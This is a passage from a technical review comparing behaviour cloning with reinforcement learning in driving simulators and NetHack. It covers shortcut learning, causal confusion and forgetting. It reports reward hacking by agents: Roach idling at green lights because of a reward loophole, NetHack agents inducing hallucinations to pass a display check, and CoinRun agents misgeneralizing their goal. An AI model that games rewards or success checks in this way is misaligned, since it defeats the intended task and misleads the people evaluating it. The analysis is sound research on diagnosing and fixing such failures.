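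An hour of driving at 20 decisions per second is 72,000 decisions, so small errors clearly did not build up as they do in the worst case, possibly because each demonstration began up to 25 cm and 3 degrees off course and the Autopilot had errors to correct. But the clone drove on empty roads, and its lane points came from the simulator's exact map, which is available in every town, so following them may have been enough to drive in the new one. Kieto classes the long drives, the new town and the recoveries as observations and gives no counts of routes completed or infractions. These results can't be compared with PlanT 2.0's loss in Town13, where the car had to deal with traffic.

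### Combining imitation with a reward

The self-driving car company Waymo tested a mixed objective on a larger scale in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. Its method, BC-SAC, is reinforcement learning with a cloning term added to the policy's objective. The policy learned from more than 100,000 miles of city driving by people, and its reward covered only collisions and leaving the road.

Imitation alone could already do well on easy test situations, which the recordings covered well. On the most difficult ones, the method combining imitation and reward reduced failures by more than 38%. Waymo explains that the imitation and reward terms both guide the policy in familiar states, and that the policy can still learn from the reward in states without demonstrations. The test sorted situations by how likely a collision was, so it measures performance in rare and dangerous traffic rather than after a change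 of city or vehicle.

The two terms also cover each other's gaps. Jaeger and colleagues point out that Waymo's reward doesn't include progress. If other cars reacted normally, a car that never moved would earn the highest possible reward. BC-SAC learned to drive because the people it copied were driving, and because the replayed traffic would hit a stationary car. CaRL doesn't need this help because it is rewarded for progress, but someone had to design a reward that leads to acceptable driving without examples.

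Waymo's teachers were human drivers, so the result doesn't show how much a reward would add to a clone of a hand-written planner. Human drivers also lack the access to a simulator's hidden settings that makes PDM-Lite hard to copy. *RoG-DAgger* gives a rough comparison in CARLA for TakeVLA, a published driving model trained partly with reinforcement learning. A version rebuilt without the reinforcement learning stage scored 87.6 on Bench2Drive, against 89.7 for the original. The difference is small, and the two versions also used different training software.

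## Shortcuts copied from a teacher and shortcuts found through a reward

A policy can do well in training by relying on a shortcut that happens to work there, and then fail when the shortcut stops working. A shortcut is inherited if a clone picks it up from its teacher's behaviour or data, and reward-found if a policy learns it because it earns reward without achieving the intended task. Researchers have closely examined one driving policy trained each way. The clone is PlanT 2.0, which matched its hand-written teacher, PDM-Lite, on familiar routes. The other is Roach, an early planner trained on reward.

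### What PlanT 2.0 does when the scene changes

PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects with their positions and sizes instead of a camera image, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move, turn or delete a single object and see how the planned path and speed changed.

They first tested the clone on roadworks that block the car's lane with a large warning sign and a row of cones, and it correctly planned a path around them. When they moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, and then to the right-hand side, the clone still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the sign in the lane but removed the cones, it planned to drive straight into the sign. CARLA's roadworks all look much alike, and the clone's input lists static objects only when they belong to roadworks. Cones on the list were therefore a reliable sign that PDM-Lite was about to change lanes, so the clone never had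 to learn to tell whether an object was in its way.

When the car was placed closer to the roadworks, it had to steer more sharply to change lanes in time, but the clone planned its usual gentle curve and would have hit the obstacle. The clone had mostly memorised that curve, because PDM-Lite changes lanes along nearly the same curve every time and few training scenes include a lane change.

Another shortcut is to use the car's own angle to decide whether to wait behind an obstacle. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested four scenes in which the car should wait because of oncoming traffic. They turned the car on the spot and recorded the clone's planned speed. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming cars were still there. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, and the training data contain only successful drives, so a car at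 an angle in the recordings nearly always has a clear road ahead. The training set also included samples with the car slightly turned or displaced, which weakened this shortcut but did not remove it.

In one of CARLA's hazards, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car. The clone learned to brake before the parked car moves, because it predicts the next two seconds of driving and can recognise this hazard from its unique arrangement of parked cars. But CARLA times the parked car's move by the speed of the approaching car, so braking early delays the move. This inherited shortcut therefore causes a self-induced shift, in which the clone gets closer to the stationary car than PDM-Lite did in any recording. At distances below about six metres, the clone plans to drive on at 36 km/h, which leads to a collision.

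In the last altered scene, a pedestrian crosses the road. When Gerstenecker and colleagues raised only the speed limit, from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, the clone planned to stop closer to the pedestrian. The clone's input includes the speed limit but not the car's own speed. In the recordings, a high limit usually goes with a fast car, which needs a longer distance to stop, so the clone seems to infer the car's speed from the limit. A slow car on a fast road might therefore brake too little or even accelerate. Adding the car's speed to the input, the obvious remedy, made the clone drive worse in preliminary tests.

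Three more failures appeared on ordinary routes, and none of them needs a misleading cue to explain it:

- The clone sometimes scraped an obstacle by returning to its lane too early. PDM-Lite passes obstacles with very little room to spare, so even a small copying error causes a collision.
- On some country roads, the clone repeatedly hit roadside fences. PDM-Lite allows for the fences, but they are missing from the clone's input.
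- After a collision, the clone often kept accelerating, because the recordings contain no collisions to learn from.

Most of the altered scenes show what the clone planned at one moment, not how a whole drive would have ended. The explanations are also inferences from the training data, because Gerstenecker and colleagues did not train a second clone on more varied driving to see whether the shortcuts disappeared.

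In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) later tested complete drives on 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA hazard and the other a changed version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. PlanT 2.0's score, which combines driving score and success rate, fell 25%, from 86.4 to 64.8. It fell 69.5% when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road and the only correct action was to stop and wait. When a wall blocked the road, the scores of the four strongest learned models all fell from about 100 to zero. Most of the walls displayed a picture of a road, which some camera-based models treated as real, but PlanT 2.0 has no camera, so the picture can't explain its failure.

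A rule-based planner, which Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended from PDM-Lite to handle the new scenes, lost only 1.7% on the same routes. This shows that the scenes can be solved, but not how well PlanT 2.0's actual teacher would have done on them. The test also doesn't compare copying with reward training, because it included neither Roach nor CaRL, the later reward-trained planner.

### How a good teacher can teach the wrong cue

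PDM-Lite is right to pull out only when the road is clear, but it follows this rule so regularly that the clone makes a mistake about its own angle. This problem is known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) illustrates it with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but when the clone drives by itself, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so it may never start braking.

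The light is an effect of braking, just as the car's angle is an effect of PDM-Lite's decision to pull out. Such cues are common because the previous state and action influence everything the clone observes at the next step. Even a variable the teacher ignores can therefore be correlated with the teacher's next action. The correlation also holds in the validation recordings, so a low validation error doesn't rule out the problem. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), giving the clone more to observe can worsen its performance. Gerstenecker and colleagues use this to explain why adding the car's speed harmed PlanT 2.0.

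*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from camera images, gives an example in which a robot has to grasp a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Suppose that the cup is at position c, the bowl is always 10 cm further along at b = c + 10, and the robot chooses where to reach by the formula

reach = w₁·c + w₂·(b − 10)

Any two weights that add up to 1 give the correct answer in every demonstration. If someone moves the bowl by 20 cm, the robot misses the cup by 20·w₂ cm. It misses by 10 cm if the weights are equal, and it reaches the cup only if w₂ is zero. More demonstrations with the same layout can't distinguish between these weights, but a few with the bowl elsewhere can.

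### Why it paid to wait at a green light

Roach had no demonstrations to copy, but its reward had a loophole. Jaeger and colleagues found that the policy sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The cause is the part of the reward that concerns speed, which Zhang and colleagues define as

1 − |v − v*| / 6

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and v* is the speed that hand-written rules consider right at that moment. On a clear road v* is 6, and at a red light it falls to 0. A car that drives perfectly and a car that stands at a red light therefore both earn 1 per step, while a car that stands at a green light earns 0.

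Waiting at a green light thus costs reward at first and then earns the full amount once the light turns red. Jaeger and colleagues note that CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Suppose that a light will stay green for 5 more seconds and then be red for 40. Roach takes ten steps per second in training, and each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward by 1%. Waiting is then worth

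0.99⁵⁰ + 0.99⁵¹ + … + 0.99⁴⁴⁹ ≈ 59

A skilled policy that never crashes and earns 0.95 per step can expect 0.95/0.01 = 95 from driving on, so it should go. Consider instead a beginner that earns 0.7 per step and has a 0.5% chance of crashing at each step, which amounts to a crash about every 20 seconds. It can expect only

0.7 / (1 − 0.99 · 0.995) ≈ 47

from driving on, even before subtracting the penalty for the crash. For the beginner, waiting is the better choice.

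The durations and skill levels are assumptions, but the pattern fits what Jaeger and colleagues observed. A policy stood still at a green light after roughly 2 million training steps, and in many training runs this behaviour later disappeared. The finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights, in one example from 4 to 3 metres per second, which makes them more likely to meet the next red light.

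Roach's training ends an episode with a penalty of 1 after 90 seconds without movement. But 90 seconds is 900 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty is multiplied by 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001, so it has almost no influence on the decision to wait.

CaRL's finite reward is given only for progress, so a stationary car earns nothing whatever the colour of the light, which removes the incentive to wait. Waiting for the same 45 seconds would delay all later rewards by 450 steps, and discounting would reduce their value to about 1% of what it was, so driving on is better for the beginner too. The reward itself doesn't favour an early arrival.

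The new reward also encouraged a shortcut when Jaeger and colleagues used it in nuPlan, the simulator built from recordings of real cities. Every nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finishes its route early has almost no reward left to lose. The policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for every time step without a serious infraction. These bonuses make up 60% of the total reward.

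Loopholes can also lie in the check that decides whether an agent has reached its goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, including game-playing agents that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game and so appeared to succeed. This worked in the dungeon game NetHack because a hallucinating character sees monsters as random other creatures, so a check that relies on the display can register success when a different monster looks like the target. Checking the game's internal state instead would close this loophole.

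### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn the wrong thing from a reward that has no loophole. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

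In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so more practice gave the agents no evidence about which of the two mattered. In the same way, more demonstrations would not have helped the robot with the cup and the bowl. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random positions in a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

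CoinRun is a counterexample to the claim that reward training removes shortcuts. Reward training can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut reduces reward during training. But Langosco and colleagues created the perfect correlation deliberately, so their result doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice. Their experiments also don't include a clone, so they can't show whether cloning or reinforcement learning is more prone to these failures. Training a clone of a perfect player on the same levels would leave the same ambiguity.

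The same reasoning suggests that reward training would have prevented some of PlanT 2.0's shortcuts but perhaps not others. A policy trained this way would sometimes pull out into oncoming traffic, crash and lose reward, so it could learn that its own angle doesn't mean the road is clear. By braking early, it would also experience what happens when the parked car pulls out late. However, if roadworks in training always block the car's own lane, swerving whenever cones appear earns as much reward as judging where they are. Reward training wouldn't necessarily teach the car what to do after a crash either, since Roach and CaRL both end the training episode at any collision.

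CaRL's early tendency to follow its planned route into other cars is an example from driving. The reward did not require this, and collisions reduced it, but following the route was a good way to steer most of the time. Jaeger and colleagues hid the route between junctions and widened the policy's field of view, and together these changes reduced collisions with vehicles by about a third. But wrong turns became more common, and the driving score fell from 41 to 31 until much longer training made up for the loss.

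### Telling the sources apart

These cases involve four different sources of failure. A clone may faithfully copy a flaw in its teacher's rule, or it may learn a wrong cue from a sound teacher. A reward-trained policy may exploit a loophole, or it may learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. All four can look the same from outside, for example as a car that swerves for no good reason. Three tests help to distinguish them:

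| Source of the failure | Run the teacher in the altered scene | Change only the suspected cue | Compare the reward with that of the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the teacher's rule | The teacher fails in the same way | The behaviour changes only if the rule uses the cue | A pure clone has no reward to compare |
| Wrong cue from a sound teacher | The teacher succeeds | The behaviour follows the cue | A pure clone has no reward to compare |
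| Loophole in the reward | There may be no teacher | The behaviour continues wherever it pays | Higher, even in training |
| Wrong goal under a correct reward | There may be no teacher | The behaviour follows the cue | Equal in training, lower once cue and goal separate |

For PlanT 2.0, Gerstenecker and colleagues changed one cue at a time, but there are no results for the teacher, PDM-Lite, in the same scenes. Running it there would take some care, because PDM-Lite reads the type of the next hazard from the benchmark's settings, and moving the roadworks by hand may leave those settings unchanged. If PDM-Lite then swerved around an empty stretch of road, the clone's swerve could be an accurate copy of a flawed rule. The evidence that the clone learned a wrong cue is stronger for the car's angle, because PDM-Lite checks for oncoming traffic before it pulls out.

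By the calculation above, waiting at a green light earns more reward than bad driving but less than good driving. It should therefore be compared with what the policy could otherwise achieve at that stage of training, because a comparison with a perfect driver would miss the loophole.

Roach never copied the actions of the Autopilot, CARLA's built-in hand-written driver, but it picked up the Autopilot's flaws through its reward, which takes its target speed from the Autopilot's hazard detector. According to Zhang and colleagues, the detector counts cars in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, so Roach slows down for them on multi-lane roads. The detector also covers only a narrow sector ahead, and Roach tends to collide after right turns.

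### Changing the teacher, the reward or the environment

If the teacher's rule is flawed, more demonstrations only help the learner copy the flaw more accurately, so someone has to correct the rule or add a reward that penalises its results. Fixing a loophole in the reward requires a different reward. A reward learned from people's judgements can still rely on the wrong features. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this happened even after people had compared a large number of example runs.

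When a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, the reward can stay the same but the training environments need more variety. The CoinRun result suggests that separating the cue from the goal in a small share of levels can be enough. Designers must know which cue to vary, which was obvious for the coin but may not be for a car in traffic. They can also hide the cue, as with CaRL's route, but the policy may need it for something else or find a substitute. PlanT 2.0, for example, isn't given its own speed but seems to infer it from the speed limit.

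Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied scenes and a less rigid teacher with wider safety margins when a student learns a wrong cue from a sound teacher. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tested part of this by changing PDM-Lite. They made it ignore pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. They also made it more cautious, so it brakes near visible hazards, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns.

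PDM-Lite's own score stayed about the same after the change, but a student that drives from camera and laser data improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on the Longest6 v2 benchmark when trained on the changed planner's data. The network and amount of data were the same, so the gain comes from how the teacher drove. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less information from that of more caution. It also used standard routes, so it doesn't show whether the student had fewer shortcuts in altered scenes.

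The student still took one shortcut after the demonstrations improved. It receives its route as a series of target points, and when the next point lay in a neighbouring lane, the student steered straight for it and ignored the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this by changing how the network processes the target point and by supplying three points instead of one, which raised the score further, to 42.1. However, steering for the target had also brought the car back after it strayed from its route, and when the student did this less, it left its route more often.

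Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, gave the teacher less information than the student. The teachers were people who played two maze games while seeing only the area around their character. The recordings showed the whole maze, so the clone learned from full images paired with the actions of someone searching for the way. A teacher who sees the whole maze takes the shortest path, which is specific to that maze, whereas a way of searching can work in any maze.

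They support this with a bound on how much reward a clone loses on average over all tasks, including new ones. Leaving out constants, it is

R·H·( E_teacher + E_fit + √(I·|A|·log(|A|/δ) / m) + log(|Π|·m/δ) / n )

R is the largest possible total reward, H the length of an episode, |A| the number of actions and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The teachers demonstrate m tasks n times each, and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. E_teacher is the teacher's own rate of suboptimal actions, and E_fit is the clone's error on the demonstrations. I measures how much information about the specific task goes into the teacher's choices. Demonstrating four times as many tasks or reducing I to a quarter of its value halves the square-root term. However, using a blindfold to reduce I can increase E_teacher.

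In the maze games, clones of both kinds of teacher did about equally well on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the blindfolded teachers' clone kept improving during training, while the other clone's score declined slightly. Blindfolded teachers averaged 51.6 steps per maze, compared with 28.6 for ordinary teachers, so their clone had more data. To check whether the extra data explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues trained another clone on more than twice as many ordinary demonstrations, enough to match the total number of steps, but it still did badly on new levels.

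They also tested the idea on a real robot arm that inserts pegs of different shapes into matching holes. In one experiment, people demonstrated the task with a square and a star while the researchers added noise to the teachers' view or masked the shape of the hole:

| What the teachers saw | Successful demonstrations | Clone: square, star | Clone on new shapes: plus, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% |
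| Noise up to level 100 | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% |
| Noise up to level 170 | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% |
| Noise up to level 200 | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |

Masking the hole and adding light noise greatly improved the clone on both new and training shapes. With the heaviest noise, the teachers often failed and the clone performed poorly. The theory assumes a limited set of separate actions, so it doesn't cover this experiment, where the arm moves continuously. The tests also measure success on new tasks, not whether the clone relied on a particular wrong cue.

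With this method, the clone needs a memory because the teacher's search depends on what it has already tried, and each task may need its own blindfold. Hand-written teachers would take more work than human ones, because people search without instructions when they can't see the way. A shortest-path program that is given only the nearby part of a maze can't plan a route to a goal it hasn't found, so an engineer would have to write rules for exploring. If the program always searched in the same order, the clone could learn a new shortcut from it.

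## NetHack: a rule-based bot, its clone and what reward training keeps or loses

Reward training can remove a clone's shortcuts, but it can also remove useful skills that the clone learned from its teacher. NetHack, a computer game first released in 1987, provides clear evidence of this. The player must explore a dungeon of about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. The screen displays only text, and each action is a key press. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and players can't reload after their character dies, so a single mistake can end a game that takes 100,000 or more steps to win.

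### AutoAscend and the 2021 challenge

A 2021 competition invited researchers and programmers to write rules for playing NetHack or to train a policy. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that a rule-based bot called AutoAscend won. The bot keeps a record of the dungeon, the monsters and its belongings, and uses it to choose among strategies, each a routine for one kind of task, such as exploring a level, fighting or solving a puzzle.

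Each strategy has conditions that start or interrupt it. If the bot sees a monster while exploring, the combat strategy takes over, and if its health gets dangerously low, emergency healing interrupts the fight. In combat, the bot scores 34 options and takes the best. The options are to move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, to wait, or to write "Elbereth", a word that keeps many monsters away. The bot eats safe, fresh corpses until it is full and uses its rations when it is hungry. As a last resort, it prays when fainting from hunger, but never within 500 turns of its previous prayer.

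A clone has to reproduce these decisions from recorded screens and key presses. The screen doesn't show which strategy the bot is following or when it last prayed, so the clones described below use networks with memory.

The organisers ranked entries by games won and then by median score. No entry won a game, so the ranking depended on median score. AutoAscend's median was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural network category. That entry used a network only for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. Hambro and colleagues think rules had an advantage because a programmer can easily write down a long plan, while a policy trained with rare rewards seldom discovers one.

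Score is a poor measure of progress towards winning. In the early game it mostly reflects the monsters killed and the levels reached. Some teams kept their weaker characters on the top levels, where they were safer from dangerous monsters but often starved. Winning games average almost 7 million points, but one can score as little as 12,200, and some expert players deliberately win with a low score. Other measures are also flawed. For example, agents passed the display check by hallucinating in the game.

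### Scores of the first clones

Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Data*, recorded about 110,000 AutoAscend games, a total of 3.5 billion steps. They then trained policies with the same basic network in several ways and tested them in newly generated dungeons. One set of policies played all 13 kinds of character, and another played only the Human Monk, one of the easier ones. The average scores were:

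| Training | All characters | Human Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 554 | 1,058 |
| Reward only | 868 | 2,046 |
| Reward, with a penalty for departing from the clone | 962 | 2,090 |
| Reward, with a cloning loss on AutoAscend's games | 1,282 | 2,809 |

AutoAscend averaged 10,105 points over all characters, about eight times the score of the best learned policy. Combining reward and imitation helped, partly because AutoAscend's games already contain behaviours that are hard to find by trial and error. In some reward-only runs, the score stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, a pattern that Hambro and colleagues associate with the discovery of such behaviours, for example praying when starving or kicking down locked doors.

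Offline reinforcement learning did worse than cloning on NetHack. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, list Human Monk scores of 366 and 267 for the two best offline algorithms. In congestion control, by contrast, Sage's offline training beat cloning, probably because the rewards helped it choose between contradictory rules. The NetHack recordings come from a single bot, so rewards don't offer that advantage, and the game is so random that a good result is weak evidence of a good action.

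New dungeons are an imposed shift, but a mild one, because the same generator produces all of them with the same monsters, items and rules. As with Labyrinth's path-finder, new layouts are on average no harder for AutoAscend, so the clone scores low because it copies the bot imperfectly. The cause may be a poor fit to the recordings rather than the novelty of the dungeons. Giving the Human Monk's policy a different character would be a harder test of changed conditions.

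### Adding labels for the bot's strategies

The robot experiments raised the possibility that a planner could record its current stage as well as its movements. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, tried something similar with AutoAscend. They changed its code to label every recorded key press with the strategy that produced it, and collected another 3.2 billion steps. Their clones first predict the strategy, then choose a key with a part of the network reserved for that strategy.

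They tested this with a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, and with a larger model that adds a transformer, the design behind most language models. Every policy trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor. The average scores over all characters were:

| Network and training | Without strategy labels | With strategy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, cloning | 658 | 931 |
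| Transformer, cloning | 1,318 | 1,151 |
| Recurrent, cloning and reward | 1,204 | 1,551 |
| Transformer, cloning and reward | 1,326 | 1,346 |

The labels raised the recurrent clone's score by about 40%. Enlarging the output part of that network without the labels brought no improvement, so the gain came from the extra information and structure. The labels lowered the transformer clone's score. Piterbarg and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each network fits the recordings. The recurrent network underfits them, so it can't reproduce even the recorded choices well, and the labels help with that. The transformer overfits, learning details that don't carry over to new games, and the labels don't correct this.

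Reward training also added most to the recurrent network. Even the best combination remained far below AutoAscend, which averaged 8,556 in the same study.

Piterbarg and colleagues also varied the number of recorded games. The clones' average scores levelled off at around 1,000 as that number approached 100,000, and a transformer with twice as many layers did worse. They concluded that larger networks and more recordings would not be enough to match the bot. That conclusion may hold only for training runs as short as theirs. Jens Tuyls and colleagues trained a recurrent clone with 33 million weights on 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play, and it scored 5,218 with the Human Monk. The earlier clone, which had about 6 million weights and was trained on far less data, had scored about 1,060 with the same character.

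### How reward training made a good clone worse

Wołczyk and colleagues took the clone that scored 5,218 and continued its training with PPO, using increases in the game's score as the reward. They compared this with training from random weights and with three ways of preserving what the clone had learned:

| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
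| Reward only, from the clone | 647 | 1.02 |
| Reward, with a penalty on changes to important weights | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Reward, with an imitation loss on AutoAscend's states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Reward, with an imitation loss on the student's own states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

After plain reward training, the clone lost almost nine tenths of its score and did slightly worse than a policy that had never seen AutoAscend play. Reward training with the best imitation loss doubled the same clone's score. This doesn't show that the clone overtook AutoAscend, its teacher, because AutoAscend's average of 10,105 covers all characters and it probably scores more with an easy one such as the Monk.

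AutoAscend regularly explores deeper levels, but its clone makes small errors and so rarely leaves the first. Because of this self-induced shift, nearly all of the clone's practice takes place on the first level when reward training begins. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so changes that improve its play on the first level can damage its play on deeper levels before it reaches them.

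Wołczyk and colleagues built a small example in which this forgetting can be calculated. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes only one number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of stepping right is σ(w·o + b), where w and b are its weights and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The agent has already learned the way back and now has to learn the way out, which requires a higher value of −cw + b. A gradient step changes w by −cη and b by η, where η is a small number. On the way back, the value of cw + b therefore changes by

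c·(−cη) + η = η(1 − c²)

With c = 0.5, the change is +0.75η. Each update that teaches the agent to walk right to the apple also makes it more likely to walk right on the way home, when it should walk left. Nothing corrects this until the agent reaches the apple. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when the apple was further away and when c was smaller, which is consistent with the formula.

They also tested for forgetting in NetHack itself by having each policy continue from 200 games saved when AutoAscend first reached level 4. Both imitation losses consistently improved play on that level compared with plain reward training, even though training usually began far from that level.

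Wołczyk and colleagues included a small bonus for random action choices in plain reward training, but switched it off for the methods that preserve the clone's behaviour. This weakens the comparison, because in a game with rare rewards the bonus could itself push a clone away from what it has learned. Running plain reward training without it would show how much of the collapse the bonus caused.

### Two imitation losses and the states they use

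Both imitation losses compare the policy in training, πθ, with a frozen copy of the original clone, π\*. In a state s, the difference between them is

D(s) = Σ π\*(a | s) · log( π\*(a | s) / πθ(a | s) )

where the sum runs over all actions a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both policies give every action the same probability. Suppose that there are only two options and the clone would pray with a probability of 90%. If the new policy prays with a probability of 50%, D is 0.37, and if it prays with a probability of 10%, D rises to 1.76.

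The losses differ in where the states come from:

L_BC(θ) = E[ D(s) ], with s from the teacher's recorded games

L_KS(θ) = E[ D(s) ], with s from the games that πθ is playing

BC stands for behaviour cloning and KS for kickstarting, which usually means a loss on the student's own states. Training adds one of these two losses, multiplied by a weight, to the reward objective. Choosing between them is like choosing between plain cloning and DAgger, except that the training targets come from the frozen clone instead of the original teacher.

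Kickstarting suits NetHack because the clone is a fairly good guide in whatever states the student reaches. The clone was trained on complete AutoAscend games, which cover the first level as well as deeper ones. As the student survives longer and reaches new states, the kickstarting loss preserves the clone's behaviour there too.

Kickstarting failed completely in the other two tasks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the original policy had practised only from the seventh room onwards, but reward training started it in the first room. In a robot task with four stages, it had learned only the last two, removing a bolt from a wall and pushing an object around an obstacle. It had never done the first two, which were using a hammer and another pushing task. In these early stages, kickstarting penalised the student for departing from a policy that hadn't been trained on them. The BC loss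 used only states from the stages that the original policy had mastered, so the student was free to learn the rest. With the BC loss, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, while plain reward training did about as badly as training from scratch.

The NetHack comparison between the two losses is also imperfect because their weights differed. The kickstarting loss started with a weight of 0.5, which halved about every 35,000 updates, while the BC loss kept a weight of 2. Some of kickstarting's lead may therefore come from constraining the policy less, and less over time. In a robot arm experiment with more equal conditions, a penalty for deviating from the clone also did slightly better than a cloning loss on the planner's recordings.

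The clone's quality also matters. In the *Dungeons and Data* experiments with the Human Monk, kickstarting scored 2,090, less than the 2,809 scored with a loss on AutoAscend's games. The kickstarted student started from random weights and was guided by a clone that scored only about 1,060. The loss on AutoAscend's games used the bot's actual key presses, which were much better guidance. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that preserving a poor policy can stop the student from improving.

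### A skill that pays only later

A side branch of NetHack's dungeon contains Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boulders into pits. Completing them gives access to equipment that helps greatly later in the game, but solving a puzzle earns no immediate reward. AutoAscend has a strategy for these puzzles, and the clone had learned some of it.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested whether this skill survived by starting policies in 200 saved games at the point where AutoAscend had first entered a Sokoban level. Policies trained on reward alone lost the skill because they turned to behaviour that increased their score sooner. Kickstarting also had trouble preserving it, because its loss is computed on the student's own games, which contain no Sokoban levels at the start of training. The BC loss preserved the skill because it kept training the policy on AutoAscend's recordings, which include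 the puzzles.

A policy that played well enough to use the equipment from Sokoban would earn more by solving the puzzles, because useful equipment raises the score in the long run. This loss therefore differs from a loophole in the reward. Discounting doesn't explain it either, although it helped to explain why Roach waited at green lights. NetHack's training used a discount factor of 0.999999, so a reward 10,000 steps later keeps 99% of its value. More likely, the policy rarely reaches Sokoban or dies soon afterwards, so it never earns the extra score.

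The average score doesn't show whether such a skill has survived. In complete games, the policy trained with the BC loss made no measurable progress in Sokoban, because it rarely got that far. The kickstarted policy made slightly more progress, although it had preserved the skill less well. Sokoban is also the rarest of AutoAscend's strategies, and Piterbarg and colleagues found no instance of it in a sample of 4,300 games. To find out what reward training has erased, researchers therefore need to start policies in situations that call for the skill.

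### Hand-written skills and a learned choice between them

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeHack, a library of short, hand-written programs for playing NetHack. A language model chooses from the library's 78 skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. Each skill runs until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health. This resembles AutoAscend with a learned policy in place of its switching conditions.

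Without any training on the game, 14 language models averaged a score of 84 when they chose every key press themselves and 318 when they used the skills. Skills also reduced the cost of running the models by 86%, since the models made far fewer decisions. With access to both, the models averaged 291.

Keeping key presses available alongside the skills helped when the skill library had gaps. In one game, GPT-5 was caught in a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, and no skill covered this. After several failed attempts with skills, it dropped the gold by pressing keys and walked out. AutoAscend has a rule for this situation because its programmers anticipated it, whereas GPT-5 worked out a response during the game.

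Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small language models with PPO. For one version of each, they first had the model imitate 1,024 games by Gemma-4-31B, a larger language model using the same skills. The results for Qwen-3.5-4B were:

| Training | Actions | Average score | Deepest level, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Key presses | 36 | 1.2 |
| None | Skills | 216 | 2.5 |
| Reward | Key presses | 335 | 1.5 |
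| Reward | Skills | 675 | 5.5 |
| Imitation | Skills | 626 | 4.7 |
| Imitation, then reward | Skills | 1,016 | 5.9 |

Here reward training improved the imitating policy instead of erasing what it had learned. One possible reason is that fixed code handles the details of fighting and exploring. Training can't change that code, so the only thing the policy can forget is when to use each skill. Another is that the policy already reached level 4.7 on average before reward training began, so it could practise on the deeper levels from the start. But training lasted only 264 updates, and more training might have caused more forgetting.

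The policies with skills had an advantage during reward training, but they also experienced more of the game in the same amount of training. Each policy made the same number of decisions per update, and one skill can carry out many key presses. The policies with skills still learned faster when Cupiał and colleagues measured training by hours instead of updates.

The best Qwen policy reached dungeon level 5.9 on average, while AutoAscend reached only level 3.1 in Piterbarg and colleagues' tests. But AutoAscend's average score was more than eight times as high. The two tests used different settings, so they don't give an exact ranking, but an agent can clearly score much higher without going as deep. Cupiał and colleagues say their agents are still far from completing the game.

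### Agents that write their own controllers

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) has language models write the code themselves. The study gave each of six models an expert guide to NetHack and let it play ten games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter. The model then reviewed those games and revised its notes and programs before playing ten new ones, and it went through this cycle 40 times. Its weights never changed, so everything it learned had to be in the files it left for later games.

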